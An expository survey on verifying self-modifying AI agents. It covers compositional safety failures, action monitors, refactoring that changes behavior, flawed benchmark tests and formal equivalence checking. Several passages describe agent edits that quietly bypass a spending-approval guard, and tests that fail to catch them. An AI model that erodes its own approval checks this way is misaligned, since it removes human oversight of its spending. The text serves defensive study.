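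In practice, a shortage of evidence can stop progress long before any ceiling does. In an experiment with programming tasks, an agent used three methods to propose changes to its own harness, making 96 proposals with each. Repeated runs on separate tasks suggested that between 26% and 39% of the proposals met the target for gains and stability, but the validation rule accepted only two of the 288. The rule relied on just 48 validation tasks for each group of proposals, so every measurement was very uncertain. One rejected change appeared to add 14.6 points on the failed tasks, but the validation data supported a confident estimate of only 3.8 points, below the target of 5. Later runs confirmed that the change was a real improvement.

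The Two-Gate rule doesn't protect the spending limit either. If eight of 1,000 tasks require approval and a new version stops asking for it, D rises by less than one percentage point, well within a δ of 0.05. The rule also redefines the set of successful tasks each time a new version is adopted. Once the agent has stopped asking, the approval tasks count as failures, and nothing requires a later version to pass them again. The average score can keep rising while the set of successful tasks gradually changes. An extension of the theory protects chosen groups of tasks, but someone has to name the group and collect enough evidence about it.

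### Changes that are safe only apart

Damage can also come from a combination of changes that are each harmless alone. *Compositional Safety Failures in Harness Evolution* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example. One update to an agent's prompt adds Bob to the group who may use the company's bank accounts. Another update, to the agent's memory, adds a new account to the list of accounts. Each update is safe alone, but together they give Bob access to the new account, though nobody decided he should have it.

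Zhang and colleagues tested how often this happens with updates that nobody designed to be harmful. They used established methods to produce new memories, prompts, skills and tools for an agent built on the model Qwen3-32B. They then took pairs of updates to different components and ran the same request four times:

| Configuration | First update | Second update | Requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | No | No | Safe |
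| First alone | Yes | No | Safe, and still does the task |
| Second alone | No | Yes | Safe, and still does the task |
| Both | Yes | Yes | None: this is the test |

A pair of updates was eligible only if it met all the requirements. The researchers counted a compositional failure if the agent did something unsafe with both updates of an eligible pair in place and the record of its actions showed that the combination was responsible.

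On AgentDojo, a set of simulated environments for testing agents, 22 of 157 eligible pairs (14%) failed. On Agent Security Bench, 19 of 1,243 (1.5%) failed. A third benchmark had only 11 eligible pairs, of which two failed.

These percentages do not measure how common the problem is in real agents, and Zhang and colleagues do not claim that they do. The 60 AgentDojo requests were all variants of one banking task, in which a user asks the agent to calculate a refund. The updates were one memory, nine prompts and one tool, and every pair included that tool. The 22 failures are therefore closely related. On Agent Security Bench, the researchers deliberately chose tools whose use could have serious consequences, such as one that shuts down a system. The experiment shows that separate checks can miss real failures, including ones that nobody planned.

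Zhang and colleagues also tested sets of three updates, running all eight combinations of each set. They counted a failure only if the agent was unsafe with all three updates but safe with every smaller combination, including none, so testing every pair would not have revealed it. They found 18 such failures, 15 among 138 eligible sets on AgentDojo and three among 578 on Agent Security Bench.

The purchasing agent could fail in the same way. Suppose it acquires a skill for splitting large orders to fit into delivery vans, a memory that the parts of a split order do not count toward the day's total, and a tool that pays suppliers automatically. Without the tool, a person would make every payment and notice the amount. Without the memory, the guard would add up the parts and require approval. Without the skill, there would be no split orders for the memory to exempt. With all three, the agent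 divides a $900 order into three parts of $300 and pays for them without approval.

Testing every combination of an agent's components soon becomes impractical. If an agent has ten memories, ten prompts or skills, and ten tools, there are 1,300 ways to combine one item from each of two or three of these groups. With 100 of each, there are 1.03 million, and one new memory adds 10,200 more.

### What this does to the induction argument

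Changes that are each safe when added to the original system can still break a property when combined. This does not refute the induction argument for small checked changes, but it means each check has to establish that the property holds in the version that will actually run, with all the earlier changes in place.

Some systems take that shortcut, such as the *Self-Harness* loop, which merges edits approved in the same round. Teams of agents working in parallel will often have an incentive to do the same. Under FDA's guidance, manufacturers should assess simultaneous changes both separately and together, and the experiments show why both assessments are necessary.

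Adding changes one at a time and retesting the whole agent after each is better, but the tests must trigger the dangerous combination. If no test includes an order too large for one van, the agent can pass with all three new behaviors, and months may go by before a real order triggers them. Zhang and colleagues tried the method from *SHE*, which retests the whole harness after an update, and it still missed 6 of the 22 AgentDojo failures.

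Checking actions just before the agent took them was more effective. Checking every action let through only one of the 22 failures but added 104 seconds to each task. Zhang and colleagues built a monitor that maps which memories, prompts, skills and tools might affect one another, and checks the agent's next action only when all the members of a mapped combination are active. It checked about a third of the actions, let through two failures and added 33 seconds per task. The monitor benefited from using the benchmark's own definition of an unsafe action, and few companies have such an exact definition for their own agents. When a company does have one, such as a daily spending limit, a fixed payment function can make the same kind of check without a map.

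A rewrite can hide the same interactions. If the purchasing agent replaces its whole harness at once, the new harness may split orders the same way, include the same exemption and make the same automatic payments. A thorough review of the complete agent might catch the combination, but only if a reviewer thinks of large orders or a test happens to include one. If the failure appears later, it will also be harder to trace, because there are no intermediate versions with only one or two of the three parts.

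Rewriting does have one advantage here, because it can reduce the number of possible combinations of memories, prompts or skills, and tools. An agent that has kept 100 of each over the years might need only 20 of each after a redesign, which would cut the combinations from 1.03 million to 9,200. The company could get the same benefit by regularly deleting what the agent no longer uses, provided that it checks each deletion, since an old note that looks useless may be the one that makes the agent ask.

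## How often refactoring changes behavior, and how much of it tests catch

Engineers who refactor an agent's code or delete one of its old notes expect it to behave as before, and they usually check this with regression tests. How well the tests protect the agent depends on how often such changes alter its behavior and how many of those alterations make a test fail.

### What a passing test suite shows

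Liang and colleagues point out that a single differing output proves two versions are not equivalent, while matching outputs are evidence only about the behavior that the tests observed.

Programmers often judge a suite by its coverage, the share of the code that the tests execute. But a test can execute code without checking it. This one runs the purchasing agent's whole guard and passes whatever the guard returns:

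```python
def test_guard():
    needs_approval(95, 420)
```

In *Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness* (2014), Laura Inozemtseva and Reid Holmes measured how well coverage predicts whether a test suite catches faults. They built 31,000 suites by randomly selecting from the tests of five large Java programs, then ran them on copies of the programs with planted faults. Suites with higher coverage caught more faults, but largely because they contained more tests. Among suites of the same size, the correlation between coverage and faults caught was low to moderate. Stricter measures of coverage, such as whether the tests try both outcomes of every decision, predicted no better. Inozemtseva and Holmes concluded that coverage is useful for finding undertested code but is a poor target.

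In mutation testing, a tool measures a test suite by making many copies of the code, putting one small fault in each, and counting the copies on which at least one test fails. Suppose the company has two tests for the guard, both with $420 already spent. One checks that the agent asks about a $95 order, and the other checks that it doesn't ask about an $80 order.

| Planted fault | $95 order | $80 order | Do the tests catch it? |
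|---|---|---|---|
| None | Asks | Doesn't ask | |
| `>` becomes `>=` | Asks | Asks | Yes |
| `+` becomes `-` | Doesn't ask | Doesn't ask | Yes |
| `500` becomes `501` | Asks | Doesn't ask | No |

Coverage is 100%, but the tests miss one fault in three. A third test with an $81 order, which brings the total to $501, would catch it.

Mutation testing is a better measure than coverage because a test that runs code without checking the result can raise coverage but catches almost no planted faults. It takes more work, partly because some planted faults are harmless. If all amounts are whole dollars, changing `> 500` to `>= 501` makes no difference, and no test can catch it. The planted faults are also small changes to the existing code, so a model that restructures a function may make a kind of mistake the tool never planted.

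If n random tests all pass, an engineer can say with 95% confidence that the version fails on less than about 3/n of all inputs. Statisticians call this the rule of three. It holds because a version that fails on a share p of all inputs has a (1 − p)^n chance of passing n random tests, and that chance drops to 5% when p is about 3/n. The figure of 300 billion trials in the argument about a billion modifications comes from this rule.

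A thousand random orders without a failure put the guard's failure rate below 0.3%. At that rate, an agent that places ten orders a day could still get about 11 a year wrong. The bound also applies only to inputs drawn in the same way as the tests. Programmers who write tests by hand choose the cases they think of, so the number of tests they write gives no such bound.

### Six models and 3,538 refactorings

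Dristi and Dwyer (2026), in *A Differential Fuzzing-Based Evaluation of Functional Equivalence in LLM-Generated Code Refactorings*, measured how often language models change a program's behavior while refactoring it. They took 364 short Python programs from three standard collections of programming exercises. They asked six models, including GPT-4o and Qwen-2.5, to simplify each program and, separately, to make it faster. They told the models to return a program unchanged if they could not improve it safely.

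This produced 4,368 new versions. Dristi and Dwyer discarded those that timed out or failed to compile, leaving 3,538. A fuzzer then generated 2,000 inputs for each single function and 1,000 for each longer program, and ran the old and new versions on all of them. A new version counted as not equivalent if its output differed from the old version's on even one input.

By this standard, 933 versions, or 26%, were not equivalent. The share ranged from 19% for GPT-4o to 35% for Codestral. It was 22% and 25% for the two collections of single functions and 32% for the collection of longer programs.

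Refactoring to simplify a program and refactoring to speed it up each changed behavior about 26% of the time on average, although simplifying usually takes a shallower edit. But the results differed by model. On all three collections, GPT-4o changed behavior less often when simplifying, while CodeLlama and Olmo-3 changed it less often when optimizing. On one collection, GPT-4o's rates were 9% for simplifying and 20% for optimizing. The experiment therefore does not generally support the idea that a more modest request leads to a safer change.

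The collections come with their own tests, and 202 of the 933 non-equivalent versions passed all of them. The tests missed 22% of non-equivalent versions both in a collection with about 21 tests per program and in one with three. The programs with more tests were also longer and harder, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of having more tests.

For a company that accepts whatever passes, the important number is the share of accepted changes that alter behavior. Suppose every equivalent version passes. There are 3,538 − 933 = 2,605 of these, so the company accepts 2,605 + 202 = 2,807 versions, and

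202 / 2,807 ≈ 7.2%

of them behave differently from the original. The tests have reduced the rate from 26% to 7%. If an agent makes ten accepted changes, and each has an independent 7.2% chance of altering behavior, the chance that at least one does is

1 − (1 − 0.072)¹⁰ ≈ 53%.

After 50 accepted changes, the chance that at least one alters behavior is about 98%. This assumes that mistakes are independent, which they probably are not, since a model may repeat the same one in several functions. Ten accepted changes would still include 0.72 that alter behavior on average, but these would come in clusters, so the chance of having at least one would be lower than 53%.

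The fuzzer can miss differences too, so the true share of altered versions is probably somewhat higher than 26%. The programs are also short exercises, and Dristi and Dwyer suspect that real codebases are harder. But the models are old by the standards of late 2026, and each had one attempt and couldn't run its code to correct it, so newer models that can do this may alter behavior less often.

### Newer models and larger programs

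*FrontierRefactor* (Wang, Meng and colleagues, 2026) tested more recent models working as agents. In each of its 60 tasks, an agent has to make existing software faster without changing what callers can observe, such as return values, error messages and exit codes. The agent edits the code in place in 30 tasks and rewrites it in Rust or Go in the other 30. Six models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra, each attempted every task three times, for a total of 1,080 runs. The agents never saw the checks that compared their version with the original, and a single mismatch counted as a failure.

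Behavior survived in 774 runs, or 72%. The models ranged from 57% for Claude Sonnet 5 to 80% for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. Editing in place was much safer than rewriting:

| Size of the code (median lines) | Edits that kept behavior | Rewrites that kept behavior |
|---|---|---|
| 48 | 79.6% | 64.2% |
| 186 | 87.5% | 65.0% |
| 1,420 | 86.5% | 32.6% |
| 14,280 | 95.4% | 74.1% |
| All sizes | 86.5% | 57.0% |

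Edits did not become riskier as programs grew, perhaps because an agent can leave most of a large program unchanged. Rewrites did worst on programs of about 1,400 lines. They did better on the largest programs, but that result comes from only three tasks.

This is the most direct comparison of edits and rewrites by current models, but the two groups contain different tasks. The rewrites also changed the programming language, which can introduce errors of its own, so rewriting a component in the same language might be safer. The rewrites carried more risk, but among versions that kept their behavior, 76% of the rewrites were measurably faster, compared with 21% of the edits.

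If a company's tests miss about 22% of versions with altered behavior, as the tests in Dristi and Dwyer's study did, then a rough estimate is that 3.3% of accepted edits and 14% of accepted rewrites alter behavior. One rewrite is about as likely to let a fault through as four or five edits, so an agent would reduce that risk by replacing 20 edits with one rewrite, but increase it by replacing only two. This estimate counts every faulty change equally, although a faulty rewrite could easily contain several faults.

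Many of the failures were narrow. One agent refactored a Python package for handling network addresses and passed 1,564 of 1,567 checks, failing the other three because it had broken some obscure rules about how addresses divide into groups. That version would have been acceptable under a non-inferiority margin of one percentage point. Passing every check also doesn't prove that behavior is unchanged. Most of the smaller tasks had 57 checks, and by the rule of three, 57 random checks without a failure leave room for a difference on about 5% of inputs.

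These results do not show whether models have become more reliable since GPT-4o, because Wang and colleagues used harder tasks and different checks, and asking for speed encourages deeper changes. Martinez, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Software Refactoring Research with Large Language Models*, reviewed 50 studies and found that researchers define the "accuracy" of a refactoring in many ways, so percentages from different studies are rarely comparable.

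### Refactoring inside real projects

Refactoring can make a file look better but break other files that depend on it. Waseem, Ahmad and Abrahamsson (2026), in *When LLM-Generated Refactorings Ripple*, asked five model configurations to refactor 150 files from 15 open-source Java projects and gave them information about what depended on each file. They obtained 1,455 complete results.

In 106 of these (7.3%), another file still called a function that the new version no longer provided in the same form. A second check flagged 290 results (19.9%) for changes in features such as error handling and conditions. Both checks inspect the code without running it, so their findings justify a closer look but don't prove that behavior changed. The researchers also classed 94% of the results as high-risk, mostly because so many changed a file's dependencies, and that figure reflects their screening rule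 more than it reflects faults.

Only 65 of the 1,455 refactored files had a conclusive result from tests aimed at the changed code. Sixty of those passed, a success rate of 92%. That rate excludes the other 1,390 files, more than 95% of the total, because the available tests could not show whether their behavior was preserved.

This gap is older than language models. In *Foundation Models as Oracles for Refactoring Correctness Detection*, Gheyi, Melo and colleagues (2026) cite research by Napol Rachatasumrit and Miryung Kim, who found that many developers' test suites do not adequately exercise the methods and fields they refactor. A company that lets an agent refactor its own harness should therefore check whether any test reaches the changed lines before it trusts a passing result.

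*REFINE* (Waseem, Ahmad and Abrahamsson, 2026) provides a little evidence on the size of edits. It compared two ways of refactoring 150 Java files with GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8. One asked the model only to fix the problems that a code checker had found. The other had the model work through a plan, then checked the result for dangers such as missing public methods. The planned approach fixed more problems with smaller edits and removed fewer public methods. Because it combined the plan, the checks and the smaller edits, the comparison cannot show which of them helped. The researchers also did not run the programs.

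### Whether a model can judge the change

If tests miss a fifth of the altered versions, a second model might catch some of those by reading the code. Researchers have tried this on mistakes made by conventional refactoring tools, which apply fixed rules and also change behavior by accident.

*Detecting Behavioral Changes in Python Refactoring Implementations with Foundation Models* (Oliveira, Ribeiro and Gheyi, 2026) describes a typical case. A Python library had a special list class for words, whose `extend` method converted every new string into a `Word` object. The refactoring tool Rope deleted this method, so a remaining call to `extend` used Python's ordinary list method instead. The program still ran without errors, but the list now held plain strings.

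Oliveira and colleagues gave a small model, gpt-oss-20b, the changed lines from 217 refactorings by the tool Rope and asked whether each preserved behavior. Its warnings led them to 13 distinct bugs in Rope, and Rope's developers accepted 12 of them. The model caught most of the changes that a human expert had marked as altering behavior, but it also raised false alarms. Both the model and the expert had only the changed lines, so neither could have detected a fault that depended on code elsewhere in the project.

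Gheyi and colleagues tested stronger models on 226 known bugs in tools for refactoring Java. Each model was given the whole program before and after the change. If it reported a change in behavior, it also had to write a test that gave different results on the two versions, and the researchers ran that test to confirm the difference. GPT-5.4 was correct in 93.8% of the cases on its first attempt.

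In 185 of the 226 cases, the refactored program did not compile, which an ordinary compiler would detect. In the other 41, the behavior changed, and GPT-5.4 identified 38 of them. The programs had at most 28 lines. All 226 cases contained a bug, so the experiment could not measure how often the model would have flagged a correct refactoring.

Asking the same model repeatedly is of limited help. GPT-5.4 missed about 6% of the 226 cases on its first attempt. If its misses had been independent across attempts, five attempts would almost certainly have caught every case, but it missed six cases all five times. In one of the six, renaming a method changed what the program did, but the model judged the behavior preserved each time.

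Requiring a model to write a test that demonstrates any difference in behavior it reports makes it more useful for finding faults in a refactoring than for approving one. Running the test can confirm the difference, so false alarms take little effort to rule out, but there is no test to run when the model finds no difference.

### Editing the same document many times

A self-modifying agent also edits the results of its own earlier edits. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) measured how this repeated editing affects a document when nobody checks it along the way. The study used real documents from 52 fields, including accounts, recipes, music notation and Python code.

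Their method doesn't need a correct answer to compare with, because each task is a pair of edits in which the second reverses the first. For example, a model splits a ledger into separate files by type of expense, then merges the files back in date order in a new session. A perfect editor would restore the original exactly. The researchers chained ten such pairs, or 20 edits, and scored how much of the original content remained.

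The last column of this table shows what would remain after 20 edits if every pair lost the same share as the first.

| Model | After 2 edits | After 10 | After 20 | At a constant rate of loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8% | 86.6% | 80.9% | 72% |
| Claude 4.6 Opus | 94.2% | 79.5% | 73.1% | 55% |
| GPT 5.4 | 94.3% | 79.4% | 71.5% | 56% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 91.1% | 73.3% | 64.1% | 39% |
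| GPT 5 | 91.5% | 62.1% | 48.3% | 41% |

These three leading models of early 2026 lost about a quarter of the content on average, and the 19 models in the study lost about half. The losses accumulated, but more slowly than they would have at a constant rate. GPT 5.4 still had 59% of the content after 100 edits, though its score was still falling. Results from a short trial predicted results over a long series poorly. GPT 5 and Kimi K2.5 were level after two edits but 16 points apart after 20.

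Most of the damage to individual documents came from a few pairs of edits, even though the average curves decline steadily. Pairs that lowered the score by at least ten points caused about 80% of the total loss, while most pairs did almost no damage. Of the documents edited by GPT 5.4, 45% went through all 20 edits without such a drop. This is encouraging for anyone who checks each step, because a sudden ten-point loss is much easier to detect than the slow decline in the simulations of medical software.

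Detecting it requires a good measure. Laban and colleagues wrote a separate program for each field to extract and compare the content. General measures of similarity, including GPT 5.4's judgment, explained at most a quarter of the variation in the programs' scores.

Models did more damage when they reorganized a whole document, for instance by splitting it or sorting its contents into classes, than when they made local changes to the text. They also did more damage to longer documents. GPT 5.4 preserved 91% of documents of about 1,000 tokens through 20 edits, but only 60% of those ten times as long. Tools for reading files and running code did not help, and GPT 5.4 ended three points lower with them.

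Python was the exception, with 17 of the 19 models preserving Python files almost perfectly. This is consistent with Dristi and Dwyer's results, because restoring a file after a reversible rearrangement is a different task from finding a faster way to compute the same result. But it suggests that some parts of a harness are at more risk than others. The purchasing agent's code might survive many reorganizations, but its prompts and memories are ordinary prose, which the models handled much worse. A sentence such as "store credit counts as spending" can disappear from a reorganized memory file without causing an error anywhere.

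### Tests that reject correct changes

Tests often reject equivalent versions of code, although the estimate that 7% of accepted changes alter behavior assumed that they never do. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems from a set of 500 that engineers had selected from SWE-bench for their quality. OpenAI's model o3 had not solved these 138 consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in the tests or the description of 59.4% of the 138.

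In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required details that a correct solution did not need. One task was to make a diagram tool read type annotations. Its tests imported a function called `get_annotation`, a name that was not in the request, so any solution that used another name failed. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for behavior that nobody had asked for. One set of tests covered three faults in a mathematical function, but the description included only one.

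OpenAI picked the 138 problems because a strong model kept failing them, so they are not a random sample. Even if the other 362 were flawless, about 82 of the 500 would still be defective.

OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, but later withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken. In 9.4% of the tasks, reviewers judged that the main problem was tests that checked too little, so an incomplete solution could pass.

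An agent that uses tests to decide which changes to keep can make mistakes if the tests accept versions that alter behavior or reject equivalent ones. If the tests in Dristi and Dwyer's study had wrongly rejected a fifth of the equivalent versions, the share of altered versions among those accepted would have risen from 7.2% to 8.8%, and the agent would have discarded hundreds of good changes.

Overly strict tests affect rewrites most. A small edit tends to keep the names and internal structure that such tests depend on, while a rewrite replaces them even when it does everything users need. A high failure rate for rewrites can therefore be due as much to the tests as to the code. Bun's TypeScript tests largely avoided this problem because they ran the program from outside.

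Tests also lose value once a model has seen them. OpenAI found that every leading model it tried could reproduce some of the original solutions or problem texts from memory. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that the auditors had considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required an `edit_only` setting that the request did not mention, and the model's reasoning showed that it remembered the setting from a later release of the software. An agent that can read its own regression suite can likewise learn what the tests require beyond what the request states.

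### A guard that passes every test

Suppose the purchasing agent has moved its harness to Rust, and the guard stores whole dollars as unsigned 32-bit numbers. These run from 0 to 4,294,967,295 and cannot be negative. The agent then makes a small edit that looks harmless:

```rust
// before
fn needs_approval(amount: u32, spent_today: u32) -> bool {
    amount + spent_today > 500
}

// after
fn needs_approval(amount: u32, spent_today: u32) -> bool {
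    amount > 500 - spent_today
}
```

The agent has rearranged the condition just as it did in Python, where a reviewer could approve the edit in seconds. A model given only the changed line would probably approve this edit too.

The three tests with $420 already spent all pass. They execute every line and would catch each of the faults planted earlier. If the company added a million random tests with `spent_today` anywhere from 0 to 500, those would pass too, and by the rule of three, the failure rate for inputs of that kind would be below three in a million.

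The day's total can exceed $500, because the agent can go over the limit with a manager's approval. The people who chose that range assumed it couldn't. Suppose the agent has spent $420 and a manager approves a $180 order, bringing the total to $600. When the agent considers another order for $300, the old guard calculates a total of $900 and requires approval. The new guard subtracts 600 from 500. An unsigned number can't hold −100, so the result wraps round to 4,294,967,196. Since 300 is smaller than that, the guard lets the order through without approval, along with every other realistic order until midnight.

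Rust's debug builds stop with an error when a subtraction goes below zero, but release builds wrap the result around by default. Developers would therefore see the error only if they tried a total above $500.

Differential fuzzing finds the fault at once if the inputs cover a wide enough range. With `spent_today` drawn evenly from 0 to 1,000, the two versions give different results for about half of all orders. Replaying past orders could miss the fault, just as it could miss the New York rule. A proof tool doesn't depend on happening to test the right input, but someone still has to specify that totals above $500 can occur.

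## What equivalence checking can prove about a changed program

Instead of running the two Rust guards on more and more orders, an engineer can treat them as algebra. In equivalence checking, a tool translates both versions into formulas and passes them to a solver, a program that searches for values satisfying a list of conditions. For the guard, the conditions are:

```text
amount ≤ 1,000,000
spent_today ≤ 1,000,000
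old = (amount + spent_today > 500)
new = (amount > 500 − spent_today)     32-bit subtraction, wraps below zero
old ≠ new
```

The first two lines restrict the inputs to those the company permits. These limits keep the sum far below the largest number that 32 bits can hold, so the original guard cannot overflow. The next two lines describe what each version returns, and the last requires the results to differ.

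If the solver finds values that meet all five conditions, those values are a counterexample. If it proves that no such values exist, the versions are equivalent on every permitted input. If it runs out of time, the check doesn't establish whether they are equivalent.

Here it finds a counterexample, such as `spent_today` = 600 and `amount` = 50. The old guard requires approval, but the subtraction in the new guard wraps around, so the new guard lets the $50 order through. The engineer can confirm this by running both versions on that order.

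The solver represents each number as 32 binary digits and turns the rules for adding and comparing digits into logical conditions. It picks a value for a digit, works out what follows, and whenever it reaches a contradiction, records the combination of digits that caused it. One such record can rule out billions of inputs, so the solver doesn't have to try the orders one by one. Testing every permitted pair at a billion pairs a second would take about 17 minutes, but without the limits on the two amounts it would take nearly 600 years.

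The engineer can now repair the edit:

```rust
spent_today > 500 || amount > 500 - spent_today
```

Rust evaluates the second half only if the first is false, so the subtraction never goes below zero. When this version replaces the faulty one, no values satisfy the conditions, so the two guards are equivalent for every permitted order.

The solver's answer depends on the input limits set in the first two lines. If the engineer had written `spent_today ≤ 500`, the solver would have correctly proved the faulty edit equivalent for that range. With no limits, it might have returned a counterexample in which $100 is already spent and the order is for $4,294,967,295. The old guard's sum then wraps round to 99, so the old guard is the one that fails to trigger.

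### Why similar versions are easier to compare

In 1979 Richard DeMillo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis argued that proofs would never keep up with real software, because verifying a modified program is not necessarily easier than verifying the original. Benny Godlin and Ofer Strichman later developed regression verification, which makes verifying a modified program easier when most of it is unchanged.

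Their method pairs each function in the old version with its counterpart in the new one and starts with the functions that call no others. Once it proves a pair equivalent, it replaces both functions with the same placeholder, whose only defined property is that equal inputs give equal outputs. Suppose the purchasing agent's guard calls a 2,000-line function that converts currencies, and an edit changes the guard but not the conversion. The solver compares only the few lines that changed and doesn't have to analyze exchange rates, because both guards receive the same converted amount.

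A placeholder can hide a fact required for the proof. If the new guard skips the conversion when the amount is zero, the versions are equivalent only because zero euros are zero dollars. The solver doesn't have this fact, so it reports a difference that isn't real, and the tool or the engineer has to examine the conversion function's code.

Godlin and Strichman handle loops by turning each one into a function that calls itself. The tool assumes that the inner calls of the two versions agree, then proves that the outer calls also agree. This proves that the versions give the same output whenever both finish, but the new version could still run forever on an input that the old one handled.

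This method helps much less with a rewrite because many of the new functions have no counterpart in the original program. The work of equivalence checking depends mostly on how much changed, not on the program's size, so equivalence checking is more practical for small edits.

### Checking each change instead of its author

Compilers rewrite programs, for example to make them faster. Proving that a compiler will translate every program correctly is a huge task, so in 1998 Amir Pnueli, Michael Siegel and Eli Singerman proposed checking each translation separately, an approach they called translation validation.

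Alive2, which Nuno Lopes and colleagues presented in 2021, does this for LLVM, the software that the standard Rust compiler and many C compilers use to optimize code. Lopes and colleagues ran it on the programs in LLVM's own test suite, which LLVM had been passing, and found 47 new bugs. Developers had fixed 28 of them by the time of publication.

Alive2 checks a slightly looser relation than equivalence. Where the original program's behavior is undefined, the optimized program may do anything, but everywhere else it must do something the original could have done. The tool unrolls loops only a limited number of times, so it can miss bugs that appear in later iterations.

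The same arrangement suits an agent that edits its own code. The agent takes the compiler's place, and the check is the same however the agent produced the edit. But a mistake in the checker could let a bad change through, and such mistakes occur. Donaldson (2026), in *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back*, describes Equifuzz, a tool that tests the commercial equivalence checkers chip makers rely on before they approve a design. Equifuzz generates complicated designs that are equivalent to trivial ones by construction. It found that several major checkers rejected equivalent designs and, more seriously, reported proofs of equivalence for designs that were not equivalent. The checkers' manufacturers have since fixed these faults.

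### Where the comparison gets harder

Loops are the most common difficulty. Suppose the agent replaces its running total with a sum over the ledger. The ledger can have any number of entries, so no fixed formula describes the whole loop. A tool can unroll the loop ten times and prove the guards equivalent on days with up to ten purchases, but that proof doesn't cover days with more. For a full proof, someone has to supply a fact that stays true throughout. In this case, the fact is that the running total equals the sum of the day's entries. If the ledger dates some purchases to the following day, that fact is false and the proof correctly fails.

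Concurrency multiplies the cases to check. If two copies of the agent each take 20 steps, the computer can interleave those steps in about 138 billion ways. Tools can skip many orderings that provably lead to the same result, but Donaldson notes that the number of orderings left usually still grows exponentially with the number of copies.

Outside services, such as a supplier's website or a language model, have no formulas. The engineer can replace each one with a placeholder and assume that the same request always gets the same answer. Under that assumption, a version that looks up a price once is equivalent to one that looks it up again just before paying, although the real price may have gone up between the two requests.

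When a change replaces the algorithm, the old and new programs lose the similarity that made the comparison manageable. Chakarov, Geldenhuys and colleagues (2025), in *Formally Verified Cloud-Scale Authorization*, give the example of matching a filename against a pattern such as `photo-*.jpg`. The simplest method tries every possible length for the text that the star represents. With several stars, the number of attempts can grow exponentially. A faster method moves through the filename and the pattern together and backs up when necessary. The two methods share no intermediate steps, so a tool has little to pair up.

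Chakarov and colleagues therefore used the simple method as a specification and proved that the fast one returns the same answer for every pattern and filename. The fast version takes 220 lines, 111 of which exist only to support the proof. Most rewrites need a similar specification. It can be slow, since nobody runs it in production, and it remains useful for the next rewrite.

### Amazon's replacement engine

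The matching code is part of the engine that decides whether to allow customers' requests to Amazon Web Services, more than a billion times a second. By 2019 Amazon's engineers found it increasingly hard to convince themselves that a complicated change was safe to release. Over four years they built a replacement in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in proof tool, and their work is the strongest case so far for a checked rewrite.

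The engineers first wrote a specification based on the old Java code and its documentation. They made it executable so that they could run it beside the old engine and compare the answers. Purely random requests were of little use because they almost never matched a rule, so both versions refused them. The engineers therefore wrote generators that produced rules and requests likely to match. After about three person-months, they had found 13 differences this way. They also proved 52 statements about the specification, such as that a rule forbidding a request always overrides a rule allowing it.

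Next they wrote a fast implementation and proved that each of its methods returns what the specification requires on every input. They built a compiler to turn this implementation into readable Java, so that people who knew the old engine but not Dafny could review it.

Finally, the engineers ran the new engine on live traffic throughout 2023. The old engine still made the decisions, and they compared the new engine's answers against it. They started with 0.1% of requests and worked up to all of them. They found seven more differences, fixed them, and tried eight versions in all. The last version agreed with the old engine on 10¹⁵ requests. Amazon switched to the new engine in early 2024, kept the old one running for another month as a check, and found no differences.

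| What had to match | How Amazon checked it | What the checks found |
|---|---|---|
| The specification and the old engine | Generated tests, then live traffic | 13 differences, then 7 |
| The implementation and the specification | Proof for every input | No later test found a mismatch |
| The Java code and the implementation | Random programs, automatic code checks, human review, live traffic | Several compiler bugs |

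The proof covers only the middle row. All 20 differences were between the old engine and the specification, where only testing could find them. One arose because the engineers had decided to ignore milliseconds in dates, reasoning that rule changes take seconds to spread. The old engine counted milliseconds, and on live traffic this occasionally changed a decision.

Even 10¹⁵ matching answers leave some room for doubt. If the requests were independent, the rule of three puts the rate of disagreement below about three in 10¹⁵. At a billion requests a second, that would still allow one wrong decision about every four days. Real requests often repeat, so the evidence is somewhat weaker for rare kinds of request.

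The new engine was also about three times as fast. The engineers kept optimizing it during the live trial, proving each new version correct before releasing it, and never saw a difference caused by an optimization. Amazon needed a rewrite to get a specification it could prove things about, but it can now check smaller changes against that specification too. When the engineers add a feature, they can first prove that the new specification is compatible with the old one.

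However, most changes to the code or tools, including small ones, broke at least one proof even when the code was still correct, and repairs delayed releases by up to 14 days. Donaldson explains that solvers rely on rules of thumb that are sensitive to the exact form of a formula, so renaming a variable can make a proof fail. In one part of the engine, Chakarov and colleagues spelled out much more of the reasoning, until 1,100 of its 1,200 lines were proof. This cut the number of fragile proof steps in the project from 41 to 4. If an agent edited itself many times a day, broken proofs would likewise delay good changes, though they would not let unsafe ones through.

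### What Rice's theorem rules out

In 1953 Henry Rice proved that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether its behavior has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do. "Behaves the same as the old version" and "never exceeds the spending limit without consent" are both properties of this kind. The theorem does not apply to properties of a program's text, such as having fewer than 400 lines.

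To see why it is true, suppose that a gate examines any proposed agent, always reaches a decision, and accepts exactly the agents that respect the spending limit. Someone could then write this one:

```python
def agent():
    if gate_accepts(agent):
        overspend()
    else:
        respect_limit()
```

If the gate accepts this agent, the agent overspends. If the gate rejects it, the agent is safe and the gate should have accepted it. So no such gate can exist. Stephen Kleene's recursion theorem shows that a program can refer to its own code in this way.

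In *The Self-Improvement Problem*, Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) apply this construction to self-modifying systems and prove that no automatic gate can accept every real improvement and nothing else. Randomizing the gate does not help, because an ordinary program could work through every possible sequence of coin flips and calculate how often the gate accepts. Keeping the gate secret makes it harder to write an agent that the gate misjudges, but such an agent still exists.

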